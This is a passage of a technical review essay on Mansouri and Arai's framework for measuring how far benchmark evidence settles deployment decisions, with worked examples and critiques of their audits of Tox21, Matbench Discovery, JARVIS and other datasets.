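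The argument about $T = h(E)$ covers the simple case in which the scrambling involves no randomness. Blackwell's ordering compares experiments across every possible decision, so it leaves many pairs unranked. Specifying one action lets us rank such a pair, and the ranking can change with the action. Suppose one benchmark records only the test results for our eight patches, and another records only the number of files each patch touches. Neither record can be computed from the other. The test results settle whether to merge the two patches that failed, while the file counts don't settle any merge decisions. But if we are deciding whether to assign a second reviewer to any patch that touches several files, the file counts settle all eight cases and the test results settle none.

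### Ranges instead of answers

The third link is to partial identification, a branch of econometrics. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, first asks what the data imply without added assumptions, which is often a range of possible values.

METR's study of coding patches, in which maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests, faced a problem of this type. To see how it works, suppose that 70% of a model's patches pass, that maintainers would merge half of those, and that nobody has reviewed the 30% that fail. Write $y = 1$ if maintainers would merge a patch and $z = 1$ if someone has reviewed it. Then

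$$P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) \;\le\; P(y{=}1) \;\le\; P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) + P(z{=}0)$$

so maintainers would merge between 35% and 65% of all the patches. The width of the range equals the share that nobody reviewed. Collecting ten times as many patches in the same way would leave it at 30 points. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, states the general lesson: more data can't resolve a problem of this kind, though better data may reduce it.

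Assumptions can narrow the range too. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every failing patch, which would put the merge rate here at 35%. Researchers in other fields often assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones. That would give 50% here, which is hard to believe because the missing patches are the ones that failed. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

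Many assumptions narrow the range of possible values without reducing it to a single number. In one of Manski's examples, the data on three clinicians' patients put the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third. If we can credibly assume that all three clinicians' patients have the same chance of surviving, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

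If the ranges had not overlapped, the data would have refuted the assumption. Manski contrasts this with the assumption that missing cases resemble observed ones, which the data can't refute because they contain nothing about the missing cases. Similarly, the recorded evidence could contradict some of the constraints that a benchmark relies on, while others concern only unrecorded information and need support from elsewhere.

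Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide to be useful. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested judging surveys by the worst effect non-response could have on them. By 1977 Cochran was less keen on the idea because the worst cases were too large. Manski replies that when defensible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should acknowledge it. That is reasonable, but people still have to act. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) dates the first link between partial identification and decision theory to a paper Manski wrote in 2000. For choosing an action without settling on one of the possibilities, Manski favours minimax regret, which means taking the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

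Mansouri and Arai's framework has room for this. Write $L(a, s)$ for the loss from taking action $a$ on candidate $s$, and $L_{\min}(s)$ for the smallest loss that any action would give on that candidate. They propose tolerating a mixed group $G$ when

$$\min_{a} \, \max_{s \in G} \big[ L(a, s) - L_{\min}(s) \big] \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the minimax regret within one group. Suppose merging a bad patch causes a loss of 10 and sending back a good one causes a loss of 1. For patches 4 to 6, merging could be worse than the best choice by 10, while sending back could be worse by only 1. A project that tolerates a loss of 1 can send all three back, knowing that it may send back a good patch.

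Manski's examples mostly concern populations, but a benchmark report is often about individual candidates. If maintainers reviewed a random tenth of patches, they could estimate the overall merge rate quite well, because random selection makes it credible that the unreviewed patches are similar. They still wouldn't know whether to merge any particular patch they hadn't read.

Rough set theory, a field of computer science that Zdzisław Pawlak began in Poland, is an even closer relative. It groups objects whose recorded attributes are identical, then separates the groups that lie wholly inside a category from those that lie only partly inside it. Later versions accept objects in the first kind of group, reject those in groups wholly outside the category, and defer a decision on the rest. Mansouri and Arai don't cite this work, although their settled and mixed groups are essentially the same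 construction. Their contribution is to apply it to benchmarks, as a requirement on what publishers report next to a score.

### How far apart can two matching candidates be?

When the deployment response is a number, it helps to know how much that number can vary among candidates with the same evidence. Mansouri and Arai work this out when every measurement is linear.

Describe each candidate by a vector $s$ of properties, some of which nobody has measured. A benchmark probe $k_j$ is a vector of weights, and the measurement is the weighted sum $\langle k_j, s \rangle$. The deployment response is another weighted sum, $Y_\star(s) = \langle k_\star, s \rangle$. If $k_\star$ can be built by scaling and adding the benchmark's probes, then $Y_\star$ follows from the measurements. Someone who knows a rectangle's length and width can compute its perimeter without measuring it. Otherwise, part of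 $k_\star$ lies outside the span of the probes. With $P_B$ as the projection onto that span, the part outside and its length are

$$r_\star = (I - P_B)\,k_\star, \qquad g = \lVert r_\star \rVert$$

Suppose there are two properties, $b$ and $h$, and a benchmark measures only $b$, so its single probe is $(1, 0)$. If the deployment response is $b + 0.5h$, then $k_\star = (1, 0.5)$, the part the benchmark misses is $(0, 0.5)$, and $g = 0.5$. Candidates $(1.3, 0)$ and $(1.3, -1)$ both score 1.3 on the benchmark, but their deployment responses are 1.3 and 0.8. A threshold of 1.0 on the deployment response therefore leads to different actions for the two candidates.

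The general bound takes two steps. If $s$ and $s'$ have identical measurements, their difference $u = s' - s$ is perpendicular to every benchmark probe. The part of $k_\star$ inside the span therefore contributes nothing to the difference between their deployment responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rest:

$$|Y_\star(s') - Y_\star(s)| = |\langle r_\star, u \rangle| \le g \, \lVert u \rVert$$

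Now let $R$ be the furthest that a candidate could plausibly differ in the unmeasured directions, and let $\delta$ be a bound on the error of the benchmark-based prediction $\hat{y}$. Then

$$|Y_\star - \hat{y}| \le \delta + R\,g$$

The evidence settles a threshold decision if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, the prediction is 1.3, and $R = 1$:

| $\delta$ | $g$ | $\delta + Rg$ | Range for $Y_\star$ | Action at threshold 1.0 |
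|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.5 | Settled |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.9 | Not settled |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.8 | Not settled |

In the last row, the benchmark prediction has no error, but the choice of action is still undetermined. A better model of the measured response reduces $\delta$ but does not change $Rg$.

The result depends heavily on $R$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$, choosing $R = 0.3$ would shrink the range to 1.05–1.55 and settle the action. Anyone who could pick $R$ after seeing the predictions could often get the answer they wanted. Mansouri and Arai therefore require evaluators to declare $R$ beforehand, based for example on variation between repeated measurements, known discrepancies between simulations and reality, or tolerances in the field. They also repeat their analysis with $R$ multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 2. The candidate with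 $g = 0.5$ stays open even if $R$ is halved. The one with $g = 0.1$ stays settled until $R$ reaches 2, when the bottom of its range touches the threshold.

Declaring $R$ early prevents one kind of cheating, but it doesn't make $R$ correct. $R$ limits variation in directions that the benchmark doesn't measure, so the benchmark's own data can't refute it. Repeated measurements of $b$ would show how noisy $b$ is, but not how widely $h$ is spread. The evaluator also needs $g$, which requires knowing how the deployment response depends on the unmeasured properties. In practice, both numbers will have to come from physical theory or from candidates for which someone has measured properties that the benchmark doesn't.

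A positive $g$ doesn't prove that a group is mixed either. If a physical law ties $h$ to $b$, the two candidates in the example may not both exist, and the evidence might still settle the action. Real responses are also rarely linear. For a smooth curved response, Mansouri and Arai replace the probes with local gradients and add a term for curvature, which gives $R\,g_J + \tfrac{1}{2} L R^2$, where $g_J$ is the local version of $g$ and $L$ bounds how sharply the deployment response curves. With $L = 0.4$ and $R = 1$, the extra term is 0.2, which widens the settled range in the table from 1.1–1.5 to 0.9–1.7, so the evidence no longer settles the action.

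### The simulations

Mansouri and Arai tested these formulas on simulated candidates whose hidden properties they knew. Such a simulation can show that a failure is possible and that the formulas detect it when given the right inputs. It can't show how common or large the failure is in real benchmarks, because that depends on how much of the deployment response a benchmark misses, which Mansouri and Arai chose themselves in the simulation.

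Their test of conformal prediction used eight hidden properties and four benchmark probes, which overlapped and so covered only three independent directions. The simulated labels had a little noise (a standard deviation of 0.05). Prediction ranges fitted on the benchmark response, with a target of 95% coverage, contained 94.98% of the true benchmark values but only 10.07% of the deployment values. Both percentages are averages over 50 repetitions with different geometries and data.

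Conformal prediction worked as intended when Mansouri and Arai fitted the ranges on deployment labels, and the ranges contained the deployment response 94.42% of the time. A laboratory that can obtain some deployment labels therefore has a straightforward remedy. The linear formula reached 94.91% coverage without any deployment labels, but it needed $g$ and $R$, which the experimenters could supply. High coverage also doesn't guarantee that a range is useful, since a range can contain the true value simply by being very wide.

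Two common warning signals had little correlation with the gap between what the benchmark covered and what the deployment needed. These were Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is, and disagreement among 50 models, each trained on a different resample of the data. This makes sense because a candidate can look ordinary, and all 50 models can agree about its benchmark response, while an unmeasured property pushes its deployment response across the threshold.

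A further simulation set benchmark error to zero ($\delta = 0$) and raised $g$ from 0 to 1. The evidence settled the action for 100% of candidates at $g = 0$, 69.9% at $g = 0.5$, and 45.4% at $g = 1$. This decline follows from the formula because, with no benchmark error, the evidence settles the action only for candidates whose prediction is more than $Rg$ from the threshold. A larger $g$ therefore widens the range in which the action remains unsettled. The exact percentages depend on how many simulated candidates lay near the threshold. When Mansouri and Arai added a measurement of the missing direction, the share stayed at 100% at every value of $g$.

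#### Which model to pick

The simulated model that had the lowest benchmark error but settled only 6 of its top 100 candidates was one of five, in a space with ten properties. The deployment response gave equal weight to eight of those properties. The models differed in how many independent directions they covered: 3, 4, 6, 7 or 8. If a model covers exactly $r$ of the eight relevant properties, the part it misses has length

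$$g = \sqrt{\frac{8 - r}{8}}$$

which is 0.79 for a model that covers three, 0.35 for one that covers seven, and 0 for one that covers all eight. A narrow model can be very accurate about the few properties the benchmark rewards and still miss most of what matters in deployment.

Mansouri and Arai repeated the comparison 50 times. In the version built to have this structure, the model with the lowest benchmark error was never the best at settling actions, which mostly confirms that the construction worked. In a more interesting control, all the models had equal noise, and the two criteria picked different models in 72% of runs. If one of the five models is best at settling actions, a random pick would miss it 80% of the time, so benchmark error was only a slightly better guide than chance in this control.

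#### What a constraint can add

The last simulation tested a trusted constraint. It had 100 runs of 1,000 candidates each. The benchmark recorded a number $b$ between −1 and 1, and the deployment response was

$$y_\star = b + 0.9h$$

with a threshold of 0.4. The hidden property $h$ followed a sine curve closely: $h = \sin(\pi b) + u$, where $u$ was between −0.12 and 0.12.

An evaluator who knows only that $h$ lies between −1.2 and 1.2 must allow for $y_\star$ being anywhere within 1.08 of $b$. The evaluator then can't be certain that any candidate exceeds the threshold, because $b$ would have to be above 1.48, which is outside its range. The evaluator can be certain that a candidate falls short only if $b$ is at most −0.68. If $b$ is spread evenly over its range, that covers 16% of candidates, and Mansouri and Arai report 16.1%. An evaluator who knows the sine relation must allow only for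 $u$, which moves $y_\star$ by at most 0.108, so the action is undecided only when $b$ is between roughly 0.08 and 0.14. In the simulation, the share of candidates whose action was settled rose to 97.0%, and neither method certified a wrong action.

Acting on the benchmark evidence alone produced wrong decisions for 15.0% of candidates. This is about what one would expect from comparing $b$ itself with 0.4, because the true crossing point is near $b = 0.11$ and the candidates between those values make up about 15% of the range. A cutoff near 0.11 would have avoided most of these errors using the same evidence. The candidates were the same in both analyses, and $b$ alone determined the right action for about 97% of them. The constraint gave a reason to believe this, but someone with enough past deployment results could have found the cutoff without knowing the sine relation.

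The constraint also has to be true. Suppose $h$ followed $-\sin(\pi b)$ instead. The evaluator would expect a candidate with $b = 0.5$ to have a deployment response of about 1.4 and would approve the candidate, but the real response would be about −0.4. The benchmark records only $b$, so its data would be the same whether or not the constraint held. Measuring $h$ or $y_\star$ directly on even a few such candidates would reveal the mistake.

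## The share of decisions the evidence settles

Sorting candidates into evidence groups shows where a benchmark's records are enough to choose an action and where they aren't. To print that next to a score, a publisher needs a number. The most direct one is the settled share, the fraction of candidates in groups whose members all call for the same action. Mansouri and Arai call it the certifiable fraction and compute it as

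$$\text{Cert} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} |G_z|\;\mathbf{1}\{D \text{ is constant on } G_z\}, \qquad \text{Amb} = 1 - \text{Cert}$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $G_z$ is the group with record $z$, and $|G_z|$ is its size. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a group whose members agree and 0 for a mixed one, so the sum counts the candidates in unmixed groups. Amb is the ambiguous share.

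People still have to do something with a mixed group. If there are two possible actions and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best they can do is take the commoner action in each group. With $p_z$ as the fraction of group $z$ that calls for action 1, this rule has an error rate of

$$\text{Err} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} |G_z| \min\{p_z,\, 1-p_z\}$$

An error rate of 2% sounds good until one learns that only 2% of the candidates are unsafe, in which case calling everything safe would do just as well. Mansouri and Arai therefore divide Err by the error of always choosing whichever action is commoner overall:

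$$\rho = \frac{\text{Err}}{\min\{P(D{=}1),\, P(D{=}0)\}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the evidence determines every action. If it is 1, someone who uses the evidence makes as many mistakes as someone who ignores it.

### A worked example

Suppose a chemist has 100 compounds in three evidence groups, and should drop the unsafe ones and keep the rest.

| Group | Compounds | Unsafe | Mixed? | Best single action | Mistakes |
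|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | no | keep | 0 |
| B | 30 | 6 | yes | keep | 6 |
| C | 20 | 15 | yes | drop | 5 |

Only group A is unmixed, so the settled and ambiguous shares are both 50%. The best rule makes 11 mistakes, an error rate of 11%. A chemist who kept every compound would be wrong about the 21 unsafe ones, an error rate of 21%. So $\rho$ is 11/21, or about 0.52, which means that using the evidence roughly halves the number of mistakes.

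If one of the 50 compounds in group A turns out to be unsafe, the settled share falls from 50% to zero, but the error rate rises only from 11% to 12%, and $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.55. The chemist is hardly worse off. The settled share falls so far because it counts only guarantees, and no group has one any longer. Readers who see a settled share of zero should therefore check the error rate before concluding that the evidence is worthless.

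### Tolerating small losses

Mansouri and Arai's loss-tolerant rule accepts a mixed group if some action is never worse than the best choice by more than $\epsilon$. This doesn't fix the problem, because a small change in $\epsilon$ can change the settled share a lot. Suppose keeping an unsafe compound has a loss of 10 and dropping a safe one has a loss of 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, groups B and C both pass, since dropping a compound never loses more than 1, and the settled share of the original example rises from 50% to 100%. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the share is 50% again.

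The rule allows an action that risks a small loss but not one that risks a large loss, however rare that loss is. If one of the 50 compounds in group A is unsafe, keeping the group could lose 10 on that compound, so the only action the rule allows is to drop all 50, including the 49 safe ones. The result would be the same if 25 of the 50 were unsafe.

An average handles rare exceptions better. Mansouri and Arai also define the smallest average loss that any rule based on the evidence can achieve:

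$$R = \min_{\varphi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} L(\varphi(E(s)), s)$$

When both mistakes have a loss of 1, this equals Err. With the 10-to-1 losses, the chemist should keep group A, which loses nothing. She should drop group B, because dropping it loses 24 and keeping it would lose 60. Dropping group C loses 5. The total loss is 29, or 0.29 per compound. One unsafe compound in group A would raise this to 0.39, which fairly reflects the damage.

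The best action for group B has changed from "keep" to "drop", although the evidence is the same. Reporting only the error rate treats both mistakes as equally bad, and a reader who considers one worse may need the counts for each group to work out what to do.

### What "certified" means

Mansouri and Arai use "certified" in three senses, which offer quite different assurance.

Exact certification applies to a finite list of candidates whose right actions someone already knows. It is not statistical, but nobody needs it to decide what to do with the candidates on the list. It is useful as a check on the kind of evidence the benchmark collects.

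Calibration certification is for candidates whose right action nobody knows yet. An evaluator sorts some candidates whose right action is known into groups, finds the groups whose members all appear to have the same right action, and applies that action to new candidates with the same record. The result is an observed error rate, which can be above zero.

Predicted certification relies on a model of how the unmeasured properties behave, as the ranges of the form $\delta + Rg$ do.

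With calibration certification, an evaluator has to decide how many agreeing cases are enough. In their test on toxicity data, Mansouri and Arai required at least 50. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all compounds with a certain record are exceptions. A random sample of 50 contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^{50}$, which drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

At 95% confidence, 50 unanimous cases rule out only exception rates above 5.8%. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 50 would still be unanimous 13% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 unanimous cases. Checking many groups requires a stricter test, because some will be unanimous by chance. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in ten groups at once can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the bound for 50 cases to 10.1%.

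All these figures assume that the new candidates resemble the old ones with the same record. A chemist who moves to a different family of compounds cannot rely on even the 5.8%.

### Five audits

Mansouri and Arai measured the share of decisions the evidence settles in five public datasets: Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests; Matbench Discovery and JARVIS-Leaderboard, which score models that predict material properties; a computer search for materials that could hold quantum bits; and a small set of handwritten digits.

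| Dataset | Evidence | What the action depends on | Grouping | Ambiguous share | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | Results of seven receptor assays | Result of an eighth assay, SR-p53 | Identical results | 97.9% | 0.85 |
| Matbench Discovery | A model's predicted formation energy | Whether the crystal is stable | 20 equal-sized bins | 100% (median of 67 prediction files) | 1.00 |
| JARVIS | A model's predicted formation energy | Whether the band gap is above 1.0 electronvolt | 20 equal-sized bins | 100% (median of 15 models) | 0.89 |
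| Spin defects | The host material's performance on its own | Its performance on a substrate | All reported substrates for one host | 23.0% (43 of 187 hosts) | 0.98 |
| Digits | Predicted digit, whether it was right, and confidence in tenths | Whether the model is also right on four distorted versions | Identical records | 22.7% (median over eight classifiers and 25 splits) | 0.65 |

The ambiguous share and $\rho$ rank the datasets differently. The evidence settles the decision for 77% of the spin-defect hosts and for hardly any Tox21 compounds, but measured by $\rho$, the evidence is more helpful for Tox21. A high settled share can occur with a $\rho$ near 1 when nearly all the settled cases call for the more common action, which someone without the evidence would have chosen anyway.

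### Sixty compounds that unsettle four thousand

Tox21 began as a contest in 2014. *ToxicBlend* (2018) describes its twelve assays, or laboratory tests. Seven measure how a compound acts on nuclear receptors, such as those for oestrogen and androgen, and five measure cell stress. Mansouri and Arai took the seven receptor results as evidence and asked whether they settle the result of SR-p53, a stress assay that responds to DNA damage.

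About a third of the results in the contest data are missing, according to *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025). Some later versions of the dataset fill the gaps with zeros, which makes untested compounds look inactive unless a developer masks those zeros. Mansouri and Arai avoided this problem by keeping only compounds with all eight results. The version they started from has 7,831 molecules, according to *Ontology Pre-training for Poison Prediction* (2023), and their error counts imply that about 4,400 were left. The compounds they kept may not be typical of the full dataset.

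The abstract of their paper refers to "97.9% mixed Tox21 fibers". The figure is almost certainly a share of compounds, though the wording suggests a share of groups. Seven yes-or-no results allow at most 128 groups, and rare combinations of results will often belong to a single compound, which can't form a mixed group, so it would be odd if 97.9% of the groups were mixed. The formula for the ambiguous share also counts candidates rather than groups. On this reading, the seven assays settle the SR-p53 result for 2.1% of the compounds.

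On compounds held out for testing, however, the rule of choosing the more common answer in each group was wrong only 1.19% of the time. Both figures are possible because active compounds are rare. If 1.19% is about 0.85 of the error from calling every compound inactive, then only around 1.4% of the compounds are active, or roughly 60 out of 4,400. The groups that contain these 60 or so hold about 4,300 compounds in total, so almost every inactive compound shares its record with an active one.

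For most of the compounds, an ambiguous share of 97.9% makes the evidence look worse than it is, since "inactive" is nearly always the right answer. The error rate of 1.19%, however, makes the evidence look better than it is, because a toxicologist runs the assay to find the active compounds, and a rule with a $\rho$ of 0.85 probably misses most of them.

The requirement of 50 unanimous cases is also weaker because active compounds are rare. If 1.4% of compounds are active, a group of 50 will contain no active compound about half the time, even if the grouping has nothing to do with toxicity. A limit of 5.8% is four times the overall rate, so a group could meet the requirement and still be more dangerous than average.

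### What the Matbench Discovery audit left out

Matbench Discovery's settled share of 0% needs more scrutiny, because the benchmark exists to help people decide which crystals are stable and its best models do this well.

A crystal's formation energy is the energy gained or lost when it forms from its pure elements. A very negative value suggests that the crystal is stable but doesn't prove it, because the same atoms might have even lower energy as other materials. The convex hull gives the lowest energy that known materials, or mixtures of them, can reach at each composition. A crystal above the hull tends to break down into those materials.

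Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, built the benchmark around this comparison. A model predicts a crystal's energy, and the benchmark subtracts the hull energy at that crystal's composition, $x$:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{hull}} = \hat{e}_{\text{form}} - e_{\text{hull}}(x)$$

The benchmark counts a model as predicting that a crystal is stable if the predicted formation energy is at or below the hull. Suppose a model predicts a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom for two crystals with different compositions. If the hull is at −0.9 for the first and −1.3 for the second, the first is 0.1 below its hull and counts as predicted stable, while the second is 0.3 above and counts as predicted unstable. In Mansouri and Arai's audit, the two crystals have the same evidence because the audit groups them by formation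 energy alone.

Users of the benchmark do have the hull, which comes from the Materials Project, a public database, and doesn't change with the model. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that any error in the predicted formation energy carries over unchanged to the distance from the hull. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *CrystalJev* that the hull energy at a candidate's composition is available before anyone runs a calculation on the candidate.

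Omitting the hull greatly increases the error rate. With formation energy alone, the best rule in the audit is wrong about 18.8% of crystals, and $\rho$ is 1.00, so it does no better than calling every crystal unstable. With the hull, the model eSEN-30M-OAM classifies 97.7% of crystals correctly on the leaderboard. About 15% of the crystals in that test set are stable, so an error rate of 2.3% corresponds to a $\rho$ of at most 0.15. (The two test sets differ somewhat, because the leaderboard removes duplicates and the audit appears to have kept them.) The leaderboard's main metric is F1, which combines the share of predicted-stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the model finds. eSEN-30M-OAM scored 0.925, and by November 2026 the leading score was 0.935, according to *ILMlip* (2026).

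Riebesell and colleagues had made the audit's basic point themselves. They chose distance from the hull over formation energy because earlier work had found that models could predict formation energies quite accurately but still predict stability poorly. They also give an example in which the more accurate model makes worse decisions. CGCNN+P has a smaller average energy error than CGCNN (0.113 against 0.138 electronvolts per atom) but a slightly lower F1 score, because more of its predictions fall close to the hull, where a small error can change whether a material is classified as stable.

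#### What remains open once the hull is included

Including the hull may not raise the exact settled share much, because the audit's bins hold about 12,850 crystals each and a single exception makes a bin mixed. Finding which decisions are still open requires examining how the chance of stability changes with distance from the hull, as Kang and colleagues did for 65 models on the leaderboard.

A model's prediction often leaves the stability of a crystal near the hull unclear. Among crystals that a model places within 5 millielectronvolts per atom of the hull, 37% to 57% are stable for models trained on the largest datasets, and 19% to 46% for models trained only on Materials Project data. These fractions are often below half because 1.6 times as many candidates lie just above the hull as just below it, so errors move more unstable crystals across it than stable ones.

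For the best models, however, the unclear zone is narrow. Kang and colleagues measured the range of predicted distances over which the chance of stability is between 20% and 80%. This range is 6 or 7 millielectronvolts wide for the best models, 146 for the older MACE-MP-0, and 566 for ALIGNN, which predicts energies without simulating how the atoms settle.

They also measured how long a shortlist each model can support if, on average, at most 10% of the crystals on it may be unstable. This is a form of calibration certification that tolerates some mistakes instead of requiring unanimity. The shortlists range from 41 crystals for the weakest model to 33,488 for the strongest, and they can differ greatly even between models with almost the same F1 score. Allegro-MP-L and Nequix MP both score 0.751, but one supports a shortlist of 1,484 crystals and the other 11,240. A laboratory choosing between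 them on F1 would not see this difference. At a tolerance of 20%, the big differences between such pairs disappear, so a report would have to state the tolerance too.

This result supports Mansouri and Arai's proposal better than their own audit of the benchmark does. It is based on the evidence people actually have, and it still shows something that matters for a decision and is not visible in the ranking.

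The shortlists depend on labelled crystals that resemble the new ones. The benchmark's crystals came from five rounds of swapping elements in known structures, and later rounds moved further from the originals. When Kang and colleagues calibrated on the first two rounds and selected from the last two, 20 of the 25 models trained on Materials Project data exceeded the 10% limit on unstable crystals. 18.3% of CHGNet's shortlist was unstable. Using between 100 and 500 randomly chosen labels from the later rounds brought all 25 models within the limit.

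"Stable" is also relative to the materials in the hull. Kang and colleagues used one model to pick 100 new crystals, and 98 of them were stable by the Materials Project's hull in standard quantum-mechanical calculations. When they added materials from Alexandria, a larger database, to the hull, only 52 were still stable. If the action is to make a crystal in the laboratory, the benchmark's label is incomplete evidence, and an audit that treats the label as the right action cannot detect this.

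### Evidence about a different property

In the JARVIS audit, the evidence is a prediction of a material's formation energy, but the action depends on its band gap. Formation energy concerns how strongly the material's atoms bind together, while the band gap concerns its electrons. The two are somewhat related, since $\rho$ is 0.89 rather than 1, but few people would choose a semiconductor by its formation energy.

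*Recent progress in the JARVIS infrastructure for next-generation data-driven materials design* (2023) describes a leaderboard that hosts many benchmarks, lets users add their own, and scores entries by their average error. It has separate benchmarks for different properties, and the audit took its band-gap data from there. Another benchmark, NIST's *Model for ehull*, covers the distance from the hull. Someone who needs a material with a band gap above 1.0 electronvolt would start with the models that predict band gaps.

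Mansouri and Arai anticipate the complaint. They write that they ran the audits to explain why evidence that a benchmark releases can fail to support an action, not to show "that distinct scientific properties differ". For JARVIS, the explanation is that nobody should expect the released evidence to support the action. The audit demonstrates the method fairly, and it would catch a supplier who advertised a semiconductor-screening model on the basis of its formation-energy score. But it doesn't establish that the leaderboard's users are basing decisions on inadequate evidence.

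The spin-defect audit has a more natural gap. Some quantum devices store information in the spin of a defect in a crystal, and the information lasts only for the material's coherence time. Toriyama, Zhan and colleagues screened 1,173 sheet-like materials by computer and found 190 with coherence times above a millisecond (*Strategies to search for two-dimensional materials with long spin qubit coherence time*, 2025). A real device also needs a substrate to support the sheet, and the substrate's atomic nuclei can disturb the spin.

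An engineer might use the screening result to choose a host material, but the result leaves out the substrate, which she will have to deal with later. For 43 of 187 hosts, whether the coherence time stays above a millisecond depends on the substrate. The true number may be higher, because the public data don't cover every pairing of host and substrate, and testing more substrates can add hosts to this count but not remove them.

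### Small groups that look settled

Mansouri and Arai used 20 bins for their main results on Matbench Discovery and JARVIS, and repeated the analysis with other grouping rules, including one that compares each material with its nearest neighbours in predicted energy. The last column below, which is calculated separately, gives the chance that a group of each size looks unanimous when 5% of similar materials are exceptions.

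| Neighbours | Settled share, Matbench Discovery | Settled share, JARVIS | $\rho$, JARVIS | Chance of looking unanimous with 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.82 | 60% |
| 25 | 13.1% | 9.8% | 0.86 | 28% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.88 | 8% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.88 | 0.6% |

An auditor could therefore use the same predictions and the same action to report either that JARVIS evidence settles 27% of decisions or that it settles none. Ten agreeing neighbours are very weak evidence, because by the formula used for the 50 toxicity cases, they rule out only exception rates above 26%. Even if predicted formation energy were unrelated to band gap, about 9% of groups of ten would be unanimous, because roughly four in five materials fall on the same side of the threshold.

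Larger groups have the opposite problem, since a single unusual material can leave the decisions about a hundred others open. With bins, the settled share for Matbench Discovery stays at 0% whether there are 5 bins or 100, because even the smallest bins hold about 2,570 crystals. Most decisions stay open under every rule, and Mansouri and Arai call the results of these checks qualitatively the same, but the number of settled decisions varies with the rule. $\rho$ changes far less, from 0.82 to 0.88 for JARVIS, which is a good reason to report it next to the settled share, along with the size of the groups.

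Small groups probably make the digits result look better than it is, too. There are 200 possible records, given ten digits, ten levels of confidence, and whether the model was right or wrong. The dataset has only about 1,800 images, and each split tests on only part of them, so many groups must be tiny. Groups of images that the model initially got wrong are also unmixed by definition, because the action requires it to be right about the original image as well as the four distorted ones. The ambiguous share of 22.7% could well be higher in a larger dataset.

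### Changing the declared evidence

On Tox21, Mansouri and Arai measured how much the share of compounds a classifier can decide depends on the evidence it uses. They trained two versions of a simple classifier on SR-p53 results for half the compounds. Each version decided a new compound only when its confidence passed a threshold, and deferred the rest. The version that used only the seven receptor assays decided 1.55% of the held-out compounds. The other version also used chemical structure, represented by short runs of characters from SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. It decided 92.0% and made false decisions on 0.95%.

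Chemical structure is readily available evidence, since anyone who has a compound to test normally knows what it is. The comparison therefore weakens the case for treating the 97.9% figure as a measure of what Tox21 can support.

The jump from 1.55% to 92.0% exaggerates what the structure adds. The simple group-by-group rule decided every held-out compound from the seven assays and was wrong 1.19% of the time, so the structure cut the error rate only modestly and left 8% of compounds undecided. The 1.55% is also surprisingly low. If more than 98% of compounds are inactive, a well-calibrated classifier should be over 95% sure about most of them, which would pass even the strictest threshold that Mansouri and Arai tried. The training probably gave extra weight to the rare active compounds, which makes a classifier less sure that the others are inactive. If so, much of the jump comes from how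 the classifier expressed its confidence rather than from the evidence.

Mansouri and Arai respond to objections about missing information by saying that their framework is "evidence-relative by design", so anyone who declares more evidence should expect a different answer. They list composition and structure among the things a richer analysis of Matbench Discovery could include.

The paper is right that formation energy alone doesn't settle whether a crystal is stable. But its abstract reports a median settled share of zero for "main Matbench and JARVIS audits", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about the benchmarks rather than about one column of the paper's data. The paper defines evidence as what the benchmark records about each candidate, so it should have included the composition, which the benchmark needs to score a prediction.

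A sensible convention would be to declare only what the user will have when making the decision. For Matbench Discovery, this adds the hull to the declared evidence. For Tox21, it adds the structure and might remove the seven assays if the compound is new and untested. For the digits, it removes one of the three records, because a person using the model on a new image doesn't know whether the model's answer is right.

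Publishers will have reasons to interpret the convention loosely, because very detailed evidence, such as a serial number, can raise the settled share to 100%. The audit tool from E-zClap lists the groups and the ambiguous cases, so a buyer can see whether a high settled share comes from a few large groups or from hundreds of groups with one member each.

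## What it costs to settle the rest

A toxicologist whose seven assays leave nearly every compound unsettled can always run an eighth. First she will want to know which further test to run and how much testing it will take. Mansouri and Arai's completion curve gives the largest settled share that each budget can buy:

$$\Gamma(b) = \max_{U \subseteq \mathcal{Q},\ \text{cost}(U) \le b} \text{Cert}(E_U)$$

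Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of further measurements on offer, which Mansouri and Arai call probes. $U$ is the selection someone buys, and $E_U$ is the original evidence plus the results. The completion cost is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches a stated level:

$$\kappa_\epsilon = \inf\{b : \Gamma(b) \ge 1 - \epsilon\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it is the price of settling 95% of the candidates.

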